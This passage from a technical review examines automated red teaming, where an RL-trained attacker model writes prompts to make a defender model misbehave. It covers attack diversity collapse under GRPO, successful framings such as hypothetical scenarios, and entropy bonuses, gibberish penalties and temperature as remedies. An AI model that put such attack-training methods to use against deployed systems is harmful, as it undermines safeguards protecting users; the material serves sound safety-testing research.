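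The size of the loss is less certain than it appears in the table. After correcting for prompt length, the final values are between 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided to stop after round 12 partly because of his budget, and only after seeing that all three runs had fallen clearly below 0.75. He acknowledges that this can make the confidence intervals look better than they should.

The attackers' methods changed as well. Requests to put the content into another form, such as a translation or a list, made up 65% of the untrained attackers' successes, though there were only 20 successes. By the last three updates, their share had fallen to 16%, while hypothetical framing had risen from none to 63%. If popularity alone determined which methods spread, the opposite would have happened. Hypothetical framing's above-average success rate helps explain the reversal. Over the first three updates, it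 made up about 7% to 8% of all attacks but 10% to 18% of the successful ones.

The three runs ended with different mixes of attack families. At the final update, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes in the first run but 32% in the third, where three other families accounted for 17% to 30% each. Yet these two runs lost almost the same amount of embedding spread, so the loss doesn't require one family to dominate.

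### A fixed defender and a lower learning rate

The attacks might be narrowing because the defender changes. As it learns to refuse more attacks, fewer kinds still work. Tava's second study tested this by comparing three training arms. In the co-trained arm, the attacker and defender both learned as before. In the frozen arm, the defender never changed. In the half-step arm, both learned, but the attacker's learning rate was halved. Each iteration consisted of one batch of attacks followed by one attacker update.

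| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Share of test attacks that succeeded at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Share of test attacks that succeeded at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| First iteration with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |

The attacker facing a frozen defender lost half its spread by iteration 12, so narrowing doesn't require a changing defender. Tava suggests that defender updates delay narrowing by about six iterations. This is possible, since an attacker whose favourite attack stops working has to look for another, but the evidence for a delay is weaker. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings until after iteration 2, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. Each arm ran only once, so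 the experiment can't separate the defender's effect from variation between runs.

Halving the learning rate seems to have delayed narrowing mainly by delaying success. At iteration 12, the half-step attacker had kept nearly all its diversity, but only 16% of its attacks worked. When Tava compared checkpoints at which 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the half-step arm had retained less diversity on average (0.75) than the co-trained arm (0.93) and more than the frozen arm (0.68), though these averages rest on only one to four checkpoints per arm.

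Random subsampling and very large updates also explain the loss of diversity poorly. Each update used a random selection of at most 512 attacks, but the selection was about as diverse as the full set. The co-trained and frozen arms had a few very large updates, but attacks in the half-step arm became less diverse without any.

### Evidence for the feedback

If training concentrates on successful attacks, those attacks should be more alike than the attacker's output as a whole. Tava found that they were at all 72 updates in the three runs of the first study. Successive updates within a run are closely related, so this is much weaker evidence than 72 independent confirmations would be. But the result at the first update shows that successful attacks already covered a smaller range than the full output before training had narrowed the attacker.

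Attacks that resembled earlier successes were also more likely to succeed. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same goal in the previous batch. The new attack was about 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if that earlier attack had succeeded than if it had failed. This advantage was nearly the same right after a defender update as between updates, so about 12 optimiser steps of defender training did little to make recently successful attacks less effective.

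New attacks were also close to earlier successes more often than chance would predict. Early in the co-trained arm, the closest earlier attack was a success for 13.4% of new attacks, compared with the 9.3% expected if success had no bearing on which earlier attack was closest.

The concentration is clearest in the most common four-word opening. In the co-trained arm, it appeared in at most 16% of attacks during iterations 7 to 11, but in 83% to 88% during iterations 21 to 24. In the frozen arm, its final share was between 80% and 92%. Attacks with this opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than the others. Late in training, about half of the attacks with other openings still worked in both of these arms, yet the attackers had nearly stopped writing them.

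GRPO's formula explains why training discourages alternatives to the common opening even though they usually succeed: attacks with the common opening succeed slightly more often. Late in the co-trained arm, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. If 85% of attacks use the common opening, the overall success rate is 60.5% and the standard deviation is 0.49. If every group had these values, the expected advantage would be about 0.03 for an attack with the common opening and about −0.17 for one without it. The values Tava recorded were close to this. They were near zero for the common opening from iteration 17, and between −0.12 and −0.18 for the alternatives over iterations 17 to 21.

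The embedding distance between attacks on the same goal roughly halved in the co-trained and frozen arms and fell by 28% in the half-step arm. The three-word distance barely changed in any of them. Attacks on different goals also became more alike. In the co-trained arm, their average distance fell from 0.232 to 0.136, which suggests that the attacker was applying one pattern to every goal.

These findings fit the feedback account, but Tava did not measure whether particular successful attacks became more likely after an update. He did check whether strategy families that were overrepresented among the successes made up more of the next batch. The rank correlation was near zero in the three runs of the first study (−0.01 to 0.15) and higher in the later arms (0.30 to 0.65). Strategy families may be too broad to reveal the effect, since an attacker can converge on one template within a family,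 but the weak correlations are still a reason for caution.

It is also unclear why some attacks succeed more often. They may exploit a real weakness in the defender, or the judge may be more likely to count them as successes. Both studies are single-author preprints that rely on one judge and one sentence encoder, and no human audited the judge's decisions. Most of the analysis of the mechanism was exploratory. Neither study tested an entropy bonus or a different sampling temperature as a remedy.

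### Which tokens lower entropy

This narrowing often comes with a fall in token entropy, whose causes researchers have studied mostly in models that solve mathematics problems. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trace the fall mainly to tokens with positive advantages. In GRPO, every token in a successful output has a positive advantage. When training reinforces a sampled token, that token's score rises in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability. Since the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, these updates tend to concentrate the distribution. A negative advantage reverses the updates, usually moving probability from a likely token to others.

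To test this, Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different parts of the training signal removed. Token entropy ended at 0.018 with ordinary GRPO and four updates per batch, at 0.015 when they used only tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.884 when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. The last version averaged 42.7% on the mathematics benchmarks, against 45.0% for ordinary GRPO, so learning only from mistakes kept most of the improvement in accuracy.

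A positive advantage doesn't always lower entropy, though. The three tokens in the earlier example have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which give an entropy of 1.20 bits. The table shows the effect of one update with a step size of 0.5 and an advantage of +1 or −1.

| Update | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reinforce the likeliest token | 1.09 bits |
| Reinforce the rarest token | 1.40 bits |
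| Discourage the rarest token | 1.01 bits |

*STARE* (2026) reports that the contrast between the first two rows appears in actual training. In successful outputs, likely tokens lower entropy and unlikely ones raise it, but likely tokens are so much more common that entropy falls overall. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) narrow the cause to tokens in successful outputs that the model already predicted with a probability of at least 0.99. When they left these tokens out of training, entropy rose in all three models they tested, whereas it fell when they trained on every token. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that negative advantages also reduce entropy when they fall on unlikely tokens, which corresponds to the last row.

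Whether entropy rises or falls therefore depends on whether likely tokens tend to be the successful ones. In red teaming, this overlap probably becomes more common as training goes on, because the attacker's most likely pattern also works slightly better than the alternatives. Tava cites the research on entropy as support for his account but did not test the connection. Some of his settings resemble conditions that lowered entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Entropy collapsed there with a clipping range of 0.2, which Tava also used, and raising only the upper limit to 0.28 prevented the collapse. Entropy was also lower after training on smaller and less varied sets of problems, and Tava's attackers trained on the same 96 behaviours throughout.

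## The entropy bonus: what it rewards and what it does to the text

An entropy bonus counters this fall in entropy by adding entropy to the objective. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Ronald Williams and Jing Peng. The bonus became a standard part of reinforcement learning for games and robots, where it keeps a policy from settling too early on a mediocre action. Language models have gained much less from it, mainly because they choose among far more actions and make far more choices in a row.

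### The objective

With a bonus of weight λ, the attacker's objective becomes

maximise over π: E[ R(y) − β · log( π(x | z) / π_ref(x | z) ) − λ · log π(x | z) ]

The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty from before. The third is the entropy bonus, which is larger for less likely prompts. A prompt that the attacker writes once in a thousand draws gets a bonus of 6.9λ, and one it writes once in a million gets 13.8λ. Averaged over the attacker's prompts, the bonus equals λ times the sequence entropy in nats.

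*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) treats the entropy bonus as a special case of the KL penalty. If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, the divergence from it is a constant minus the entropy, so penalising the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. In the attacker's objective, the KL penalty therefore pulls the attacker towards the original language model, while the entropy bonus pulls it towards choosing tokens uniformly at random.

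They also note that rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing the weight of the penalty. Whether a weight of 0.001 is strong or weak therefore depends on the size of the reward. If a success earned 0.1 instead of 1, both weights would have ten times the effect.

### The ideal policy

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple formula. Let r(x) be the average score of prompt x over the target's replies, and leave out the instruction z. Collecting the logarithms gives

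J(π) = Σ_x π(x) · [ r(x) + β log π_ref(x) − (β + λ) log π(x) ]

Now define a distribution q by

q(x) = π_ref(x)^(β/(β+λ)) · exp( r(x)/(β+λ) ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of q shows that r(x) + β log π_ref(x) equals (β + λ)(log q(x) + log Z). Substituting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = (β + λ) · log Z − (β + λ) · KL(π ‖ q)

The first part does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals q, so q is the ideal policy. Schulman and colleagues use the same argument for the KL penalty alone, and setting λ to zero gives Korbak and colleagues' formula.

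In theory, the bonus does what a tester wants, which is to spread probability more evenly among equally successful prompts. It does this by lowering the exponent β/(β+λ), which is 1 without a bonus. If λ equals β, the exponent is one half, and a hundredfold difference between two such prompts' probabilities under the reference model shrinks to a tenfold one. With no KL penalty (β = 0), the exponent is zero and the ideal policy gives every equally successful prompt the same probability.

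It also divides the reward by a larger number, which reduces the penalty for failures. Suppose β is 0.2 and the attacker can write only three prompts.

| Prompt | Reward | Reference model | Ideal policy, λ = 0 | Ideal policy, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.920 | 0.740 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.214 |
| C | 0 | 0.35 | 0.004 | 0.046 |

The bonus makes B, the neglected successful attack, almost three times as common. Entropy rises from 0.42 to 1.00 bits. The share of failures rises from 0.4% to 4.6%, an increase most testers would accept.

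The example leaves out nearly everything that a language model can write. If we add 10,000 unreadable strings that never succeed, each with a probability of one in a hundred million in the reference model, they make up about one prompt in a million in total without the bonus. With the bonus, each string is still only about one prompt in 140,000, but all 10,000 together make up 7% of prompts, and the success rate falls to 88%.

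Real vocabularies make this far worse, and only the KL penalty limits it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. If β were zero and λ only 0.01, a string that always succeeds would be about 10^43 times as likely as one that always fails, but there would have to be about 10^51 successful strings for them to make up half of the output. Even if a successful prompt allowed 100 different tokens at each of its 20 positions, there would be only 10^40 of them, so the ideal policy would write almost nothing but gibberish.

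### Whole prompts and single tokens

People often use the same name for two implementations of the bonus. One adds −λ log π(x | z) to each prompt's reward, using the probability of the text the attacker wrote. The other computes the token entropy H(c) at every position in the prompt, from the whole distribution over the vocabulary, and adds λ times the result to the training objective.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, point out that token entropy is the same whichever token the sampler draws. If the attacker gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.01, the entropy bonus is the same for both. A bonus on the negative log-probability is 0.1λ for the first token and 4.6λ for the second, so it distinguishes surprising prompts from routine ones.

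The two also treat early choices differently. Shen's formula for the gradient of sequence entropy multiplies each token's gradient by the surprise of that token and everything after it. Training on the whole prompt's log-probability can therefore reinforce an opening because it leads to many different continuations. A token-entropy term that treats earlier tokens as fixed does not have this effect, because it flattens the distribution at each position separately.

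A bonus on the whole prompt's log-probability also rewards length. If token entropy averages 1.2 bits, or 0.83 nats, and λ is 0.01, 100 extra tokens add about 0.83 to the reward, nearly as much as a successful attack does. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, since padding the reference model would also have written incurs no penalty. Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. The ideal policy derived above then no longer applies exactly, because a long prompt and a short one with the same surprise per token get the same bonus.

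Combining the bonus with GRPO causes another problem. If all 16 attacks in a group succeed, every advantage is normally zero. But if the bonus is part of the reward, the rewards differ only by the bonus, and dividing by their standard deviation scales those differences to unit variance no matter how small λ is. The same happens when all 16 attacks fail, which is common early in training. The most improbable failures then get positive advantages, and some of them may be gibberish. Adding the bonus after computing the advantages avoids this.

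### From the ideal policy to training

The formula for the ideal policy assumes that r(x) is known for every prompt, but as Schulman and colleagues say, an agent has to learn the rewards by sampling. An attack that the attacker never writes gets no reward and so isn't reinforced, however well it would have worked.

We can add to the three-prompt example a fourth prompt, D, that always succeeds but has a probability of one in a million in the reference model. The ideal policy with λ at 0.2 would write D about once in 1,000 prompts, compared with once in 650,000 without the bonus. But D's success can't affect training until the attacker has tried D. If the policy treated D as a failure until then, D would come up about once in 13,000 prompts with the bonus and once in 97 million without it. At 1,536 attacks per batch, the average wait for D would be about eight batches with the bonus and 63,000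 without it.

This is the best argument for the bonus as a means of exploration, and it is a good one when the attacker has few other untried options. In practice, D competes with every other improbable string, and the bonus raises them all alike. (Training may do somewhat better than this if D resembles attacks that already work, because all prompts share the same parameters.)

The bonus also acts slowly on anything that has already become rare. For token entropy, the push on the score of token v is

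∂H/∂s_v = −π(v) · ( log π(v) + H )

with H in nats. In the earlier example with three tokens, the push is −0.28 on the likeliest token and +0.14 on each of the other two. On a token with a probability of one in a million it would be about 0.00001. A bonus is therefore better at keeping alternatives alive than at bringing them back, and it matters whether the tester switches it on before or after the attacker has narrowed.

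### Why large vocabularies cause trouble

At most positions in a sentence, only a few tokens make sense. An even choice among four tokens has 2 bits of entropy, while an even choice among 150,000, the approximate vocabulary of many current models, has about 17. Most of the entropy that the bonus could reward therefore comes from tokens that would spoil the text. The bonus pushes up the probability of any one of these tokens only slightly, but the network can raise all their probabilities together by making its scores less extreme.

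*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the damage accumulates. If the probability of a bad token is ε at every step, a text of T tokens contains none with probability (1 − ε)^T. The table gives the share of texts with at least one bad token.

| Chance of a bad token per step | 20 tokens | 300 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% | over 99.9% |
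| 1% | 18% | 95% | nearly 100% |

A 0.1% chance per step of sampling a token that spoils the prompt is easy to reach. If that chance is spread evenly over 150,000 such tokens, each has a probability of less than one in a hundred million, yet about a quarter of 300-token prompts will contain at least one of them.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, and real text is probably worse than it predicts. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that uncertainty at one position increases uncertainty at the next, because the model has to continue from its own strange text. The bonus then rewards that added uncertainty too.

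Shen derives an upper limit on the reward that a policy trained with the bonus can lose. Part of this limit comes from the bonus itself:

λ · log( number of possible texts / number of optimal texts )

For 300 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 and a single optimal text, the logarithm is about 3,600. With a weight of 0.001, the worst-case loss is 3.6, which is more than the entire reward for a success, so the formula guarantees nothing. For 20 tokens, the worst-case loss is 0.24. Actual losses can be much smaller.

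### Tests on reasoning models

Researchers have tested the bonus mostly on models that solve mathematics problems. An influential study is *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025). *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) restates the relation between token entropy H and performance R as

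R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, and it reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. On this account, a model pays for its accuracy with entropy, and training stalls once it has none left to spend.

*ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that Cui and colleagues found that likely tokens had higher advantages throughout training with four algorithms, so entropy fell at every step. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that entropy can also rise when unlikely responses earn the reward, so the claim in *ENVS* that policy-gradient training cannot raise entropy without an explicit bonus is too general.

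Shen reports that Cui and colleagues saw no change in accuracy on some mathematics tasks when they changed the weight of the bonus. Jiang and colleagues, however, cite the same work as showing that a small weight brings little gain and a large one makes entropy explode. Both accounts can be right if they describe different ranges of weights, with little room between too weak and too strong.

Jiang and colleagues ran into both problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001 had almost no effect on entropy. Raising the weight fivefold, to 0.005, made entropy explode by step 40. The distribution over the first token became nearly uniform, tokens with no meaning in context became some of the most likely, and the solutions turned into meaningless strings.

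Shen's toy experiment helps explain when the bonus can work. The experiment had 100,000 possible actions, of which 1, 5, 10 or 15 were optimal. The bonus improved learning when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when only 1 or 5 were.

The next table shows the percentage of problems solved with ordinary training, with a plain entropy bonus and with the repaired bonus that each paper proposes. The figures from Shen and from Jiang and colleagues are averages over several benchmarks.

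| Test | No bonus | Plain bonus | Repaired bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Shen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| *TRE*, mathematics, 1.5B model | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| *TRE*, number puzzles, 1.5B model | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| *TRE*, mathematics, 7B model | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
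| *TRE*, number puzzles, 7B model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |

The plain bonus never changed the result by more than a point in either direction, and differences that small may be noise. The repaired versions beat ordinary training in every row, by 0.8 to 2.9 points, though each paper was testing its own method. Shen also chose the checkpoint with the highest average test score for each method, which tends to inflate all the scores. The plain bonus saved some time in Shen's runs. It reached ordinary GRPO's best score after 49 GPU hours instead of 57 in one setting, and after 215 instead of 237 in the other.

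*TRE* provides the clearest evidence that length matters. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on the length of its answers. In the number puzzles, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, small bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy when answers could have at most 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, even the weight of 0.0001 no longer helped. A weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points at 32 tokens and by 64 points, to about zero, at 512. In mathematics, small weights helped at 512 tokens, but every weight hurt at limits of 4,096 tokens or more.

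### What carries over to attack prompts

These tests did not involve red-team models, and attacks differ from mathematics problems in ways that mostly favour the bonus. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, even if several derivations lead to it, while thousands of different prompts may make a target misbehave. Red teaming is therefore closer to the case with 15 optimal actions in Shen's toy experiment than to the case with one.

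The advantage is limited, though, because the number of good texts enters Shen's formula only through its logarithm. If an attack of 300 tokens allowed four acceptable tokens at every position, there would be 4^300 optimal texts, but this would lower the logarithm by only about 12%, from 3,600 to 3,200. Writing 20 tokens instead of 300 lowers it by 93%. Brevity probably helps an attacker more than the abundance of working attacks does, and an attacker that reasons at length before writing its prompt loses much of that benefit.

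An attack prompt with an odd word in it is also usually intelligible to the target model, whereas one wrong step can invalidate a proof. The 26% in the earlier table is then the share of prompts with at least one odd token, and a smaller share would fail. Some odd tokens may even help an attack.

The KL penalty also matters. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Huang, Lu and colleagues used one, so nothing in their objectives tied the policy to ordinary language. Red-team training usually includes this penalty, so an attacker with a reasonable β should tolerate a larger λ than the 0.005 that ruined Jiang and colleagues' model, though the mathematics results don't give the right value.

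*TRE* includes one task that resembles attack writing more closely. Models wrote open-ended replies of up to 1,024 tokens, and a reward model scored them on how much people would like them. The plain bonus slightly lowered the scores of both models, from 3.24 to 3.19 for the smaller one and from 2.88 to 2.87 for the larger. So the bonus did not help even though the task allowed many good answers. Ordinary training made the smaller model less overconfident on this task than in mathematics. The average probability of its most likely token rose to about 0.88, compared with 0.99 on the tasks with right and wrong answers. Huang, Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the graded reward. Attackers that receive only a pass or a fail, as Tava's did, may therefore become overconfident in the way the mathematics models did.

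The largest difference between mathematics and red teaming is the goal. In mathematics, randomness during training is useful only if it leads to more correct answers, so accuracy is a fair test of it. A red teamer wants a varied set of attacks and might accept a lower success rate to get it. The closest measure of variety in these papers is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Neither flat accuracy nor higher entropy is enough to establish whether the bonus widened the range of answers.

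### Adjusting the weight during training

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that the net fall in entropy under GRPO approaches zero as training goes on. A fixed bonus weight large enough to offset the early fall may therefore be too large later. Similarly, Shen found that entropy under a fixed weight was stable at first but began to fluctuate wildly after about 175 steps.

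Shen's method, AEnt, raises the entropy weight λ when entropy falls below a lower limit and reduces it when entropy exceeds an upper one. Each change is proportional to how far entropy lies outside the limits. In one setting, the limits were 0.15 and 0.24, and λ could move between 0.0006 and 0.009. In Shen's comparison, a constant weight gave similar scores, but entropy rose sharply in the middle of training and the answers grew longer, with repeated patterns of reasoning.

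In SIREN, Jiang and colleagues replace the bonus with a penalty on the squared distance between the current entropy and its value at the start of training. The penalty pushes entropy down if it rises too high, which an ordinary bonus never does. This was the most important part of their method. Without it, average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 30.6%, because entropy exploded even at a weight of 0.0001.

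Someone still has to choose the entropy limits. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) finds that mathematics performance suffers both when entropy collapses and when it explodes. This supports keeping entropy in a middle range but doesn't establish where that range lies for other tasks. Starting entropy is a convenient target but a doubtful one for red teaming, because an untrained attacker's varied outputs are mostly attacks that fail.

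### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

The three repaired methods also change which tokens count towards entropy. At each step, *TRE* takes the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 99%, rescales them to sum to 1 and rewards only the entropy within the set. If a single token has 99% of the probability, the bonus at that step is zero. Jiang and colleagues use a similar set and apply the bonus only at the positions with the highest entropy in each text.

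AEnt is less selective. Shen drops the least likely 33% of tokens in one setting and 25% in another. If those are percentages of the number of tokens, dropping 33% leaves about 100,000 out of 150,000, and the logarithm in Shen's formula shrinks by only about 3%. The method's gains may then come more from its other parts, or from tokens that the formula does not describe well.

In *TRE*, restricting the bonus to fewer tokens worked better, up to a point. When Huang, Lu and colleagues used a fixed number of tokens instead of a threshold, two worked best, with 66.3% accuracy on the number puzzles compared with 65.0% for ten. Raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% also lowered accuracy, from 67.0% to 65.7%. In the open-ended task, the restricted bonus raised the smaller model's score from 3.24 to 3.88, whereas the plain bonus had lowered it.

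This restriction removes most of the gibberish from an attacker's output, but it also removes some exploration. The plausible tokens are the ones to which the current policy already assigns a high probability. If an unusual attack begins with a word that has a probability of 0.1%, that word will often fall outside the set, and the bonus will not encourage it. The two most likely tokens may often be near-synonyms, so choosing between them may change the attack very little.

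Concentrating on positions with high entropy seems more promising. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds that words that direct or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first" and "however", tend to have high entropy. An attack prompt may have similar points, perhaps in its opening, where one word determines much of what follows. It is not known whether the positions with the highest entropy in an attack also determine its strategy.

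Cui and colleagues weaken the updates that reduce entropy most, without adding a bonus. Their method finds tokens that are both likely and highly rewarded, then either blocks their updates (Clip-Cov) or adds a KL penalty to them (KL-Cov). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, prefers Clip-Cov to a general bonus and describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, however, Clip-Cov scored 43.0%, ordinary training 44.2% and KL-Cov 44.5%. Such comparisons are uncertain because the settings vary. *TRE* applies the KL-Cov penalty to 20% of tokens, while *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists 0.02%.

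### Capping the bonus

Dai and colleagues limit how much a surprising text can earn. Their reward is

R̃ = R + ω · min( |R| / κ, α · B )

where B is the average of −log π over the tokens of the text, α scales it, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that changes during training. If κ is 2, for example, and ω is 1, the bonus can never exceed half the size of the reward. Where failures have a negative reward, a large enough κ ensures that no failure becomes profitable just because it is strange.

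The cap suits red teaming well if the judge scores success as 1 and failure as 0. The cap for a failed attack is then zero, so gibberish that doesn't work gets no reward. Among successful attacks, less likely ones get more reward until they reach the cap. Beyond it, all get the same reward, so a cap that is too low removes the incentive to write unlikely attacks instead of just limiting it.

In tests on Qwen3-4B, the bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. On one of them, a set of competition problems from 2024, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. The gain in average accuracy depended on the schedule for ω. The average stayed at 48.2% with a constant ω, rose to 48.7% with a gradual linear reduction, and reached 50.6% with a high weight early in training followed by an abrupt drop.

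This schedule makes sense when exploration is only a way of finding the right answer. But a red-team model that loses its bonus late in training is again exposed to the feedback that made its attacks similar. A tester who uses such a schedule should probably keep the attacks from all of training, not just those from the final model.

### Guaranteeing a minimum entropy

In *Entropy Regularizing Activation*, Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025) introduce ERA, which enforces a minimum entropy by transforming the network's output instead of adding a bonus to the objective. For robot control and image classification, ERA sets an entropy floor for each decision. They found this impractical for language, where most tokens are almost certain given the text before them. Forcing randomness at every position would introduce unintended tokens and could corrupt the whole text.

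For language models, ERA changes only the training update and leaves text generation as it was. If the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in a successful text have an average entropy below a threshold, ERA multiplies all the scores by 2 and halves the advantage before computing the update. This treats the text as if it had come from a more confident model.

The three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 show why this raises entropy. Doubling the scores changes the tokens' probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. When training reinforces a token, the push on its score is one minus its probability. Doubling the scores therefore lowers the push for the most likely token from 0.33 to 0.13 and raises it for the least likely from 0.91 to 0.98. Successful texts still become more probable, but training strengthens their predictable parts less.

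Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.2% on six benchmarks with ERA, compared with 45.7% with ordinary GRPO and 46.6% with KL-Cov. Kang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, entropy stays above a fixed level. But the guarantee is about token entropy, which an attacker can keep high just by varying synonyms.

### Penalising gibberish

A more direct fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a prompt is unreadable. The reward becomes R(y) − γ · G(x), where γ is the penalty's weight and G(x) is 1 for gibberish and 0 for readable text. G(x) can come from a classifier or from a separate language model that measures how natural the text is.

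In the earlier example with 10,000 unreadable strings, β + λ is 0.4. A penalty of 1 multiplies the weight of each string in the ideal policy by exp(−1/0.4), or 0.08, and reduces their joint share from 7% to 0.6%. A penalty of 2 reduces it to about 0.05%. But the factor is the same for every unreadable string, while the number of such strings grows exponentially with length. The KL penalty works better for long prompts because it increases with each improbable token, so a gibberish penalty is a useful supplement to it but a poor replacement.

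Unlike the KL penalty, a gibberish penalty doesn't discourage clear prompts that use unusual strategies, so it may allow the tester to use a smaller β. But the classifier may mistake a working attack in encoded text for gibberish, and an attacker rewarded for randomness can learn to write grammatical nonsense that the classifier accepts.

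## Sampling temperature: during training and after it

The second standard remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which changes how the attacker draws its tokens but not its training objective. Testers can do this after training, when it affects only the attacker's output, or during training, when it also affects what the attacker learns.

### The formula

The sampler divides every token score by the temperature T before it applies the softmax:

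π_T(v | c) = exp(s_v / T) / Σ_u exp(s_u / T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose that, after training, the attacker almost always picks the same one of three tokens, A, B and C.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.00005 | 0.03 bits |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.15 bits |
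| 2 | 0.854 | 0.119 | 0.027 | 0.70 bits |

Temperature changes the ratios between token probabilities but not the tokens' ranking. At T = 1, A is 980 times as likely as C. At T = 2, it is about 31 times as likely, which is the square root of 980.

The sampler applies the formula at each position without regard to what follows. Two equally likely tokens therefore get the same adjustment, even if one can lead to many different prompts and the other to only one.

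### Raising the temperature of a trained attacker

After training, temperature only reweights what the attacker has learned. How much a higher temperature helps depends on how many unlikely tokens an attack requires. If an attack needs one token with a probability of 0.001, and one other token has all the remaining probability, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of the attack from one in 1,000 to about one in 33. If it needs three such tokens, the chance rises from one in a billion to about one in 35,000. With ten, it rises from 10^−30 to about 10^−15, which is still too low for any tester to see the attack. A higher temperature can therefore recover an attack that starts with an unusual word and continues naturally, but not one in which the attacker gives almost no probability to every token.

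The extra randomness also disrupts the rest of the prompt. Suppose an attack needs token C followed by token A 20 times in a row, and the probabilities in the table above apply at every position.

| Temperature | Chance of C | Chance of 20 A's in a row | Chance of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 67% | 0.07% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 21% | 0.19% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

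*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) proves that this pattern is general: a text's likelihood peaks at only one temperature. That temperature differs from text to text, so no one setting is best for finding every attack.

### What studies of variety have found

In an early test, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, 2024) had a Llama 2 model write 100 stories at each of seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2.0. New kinds of story appeared sooner at higher temperatures, but the stories' embeddings covered largely the same range at every temperature. When 36 readers rated 31 of the stories on five-point scales, ratings for novelty rose by about 0.31 points per unit of temperature, and ratings for how easy the stories were to follow fell by 0.24. The study used one model and one prompt, and it sampled from only the 50 most likely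 tokens at each step, which limited how much a high temperature could vary the stories.

In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) measured recall, the share of a reference distribution that a model's samples cover. Random text does not increase this measure. On 165 programming problems, they estimated recall from how many more problems Llama 3.1 models solved in 100 attempts than in one. Lowering the temperature below 1 reduced recall. Raising it above 1 increased recall slightly or not at all, and raising it further reduced recall. Results for story writing were similar.

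They attribute this to how few tokens fit at any point in a text. The tokens that held 90% of a strong model's probability made up about 0.03% of the vocabulary in the programming test and 3.9% in story writing. Much of the probability that a high temperature takes from the most likely tokens therefore goes to tokens that don't fit.

Verine and colleagues also prove an upper limit. If K of the V tokens in the vocabulary are acceptable at each of L positions, and Z is the largest gap between two token scores, the overlap between the model's distribution and the reference is at most

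( (K/V) · exp(Z/T) )^L

The limit falls as T rises, but it is loose at ordinary settings. If one token in 500 is acceptable and Z is 20, the limit stays above 1 until T passes about 3.2, so it rules nothing out below that temperature. The case against lower temperatures rests on the experiments and on a separate analysis of a simplified model.

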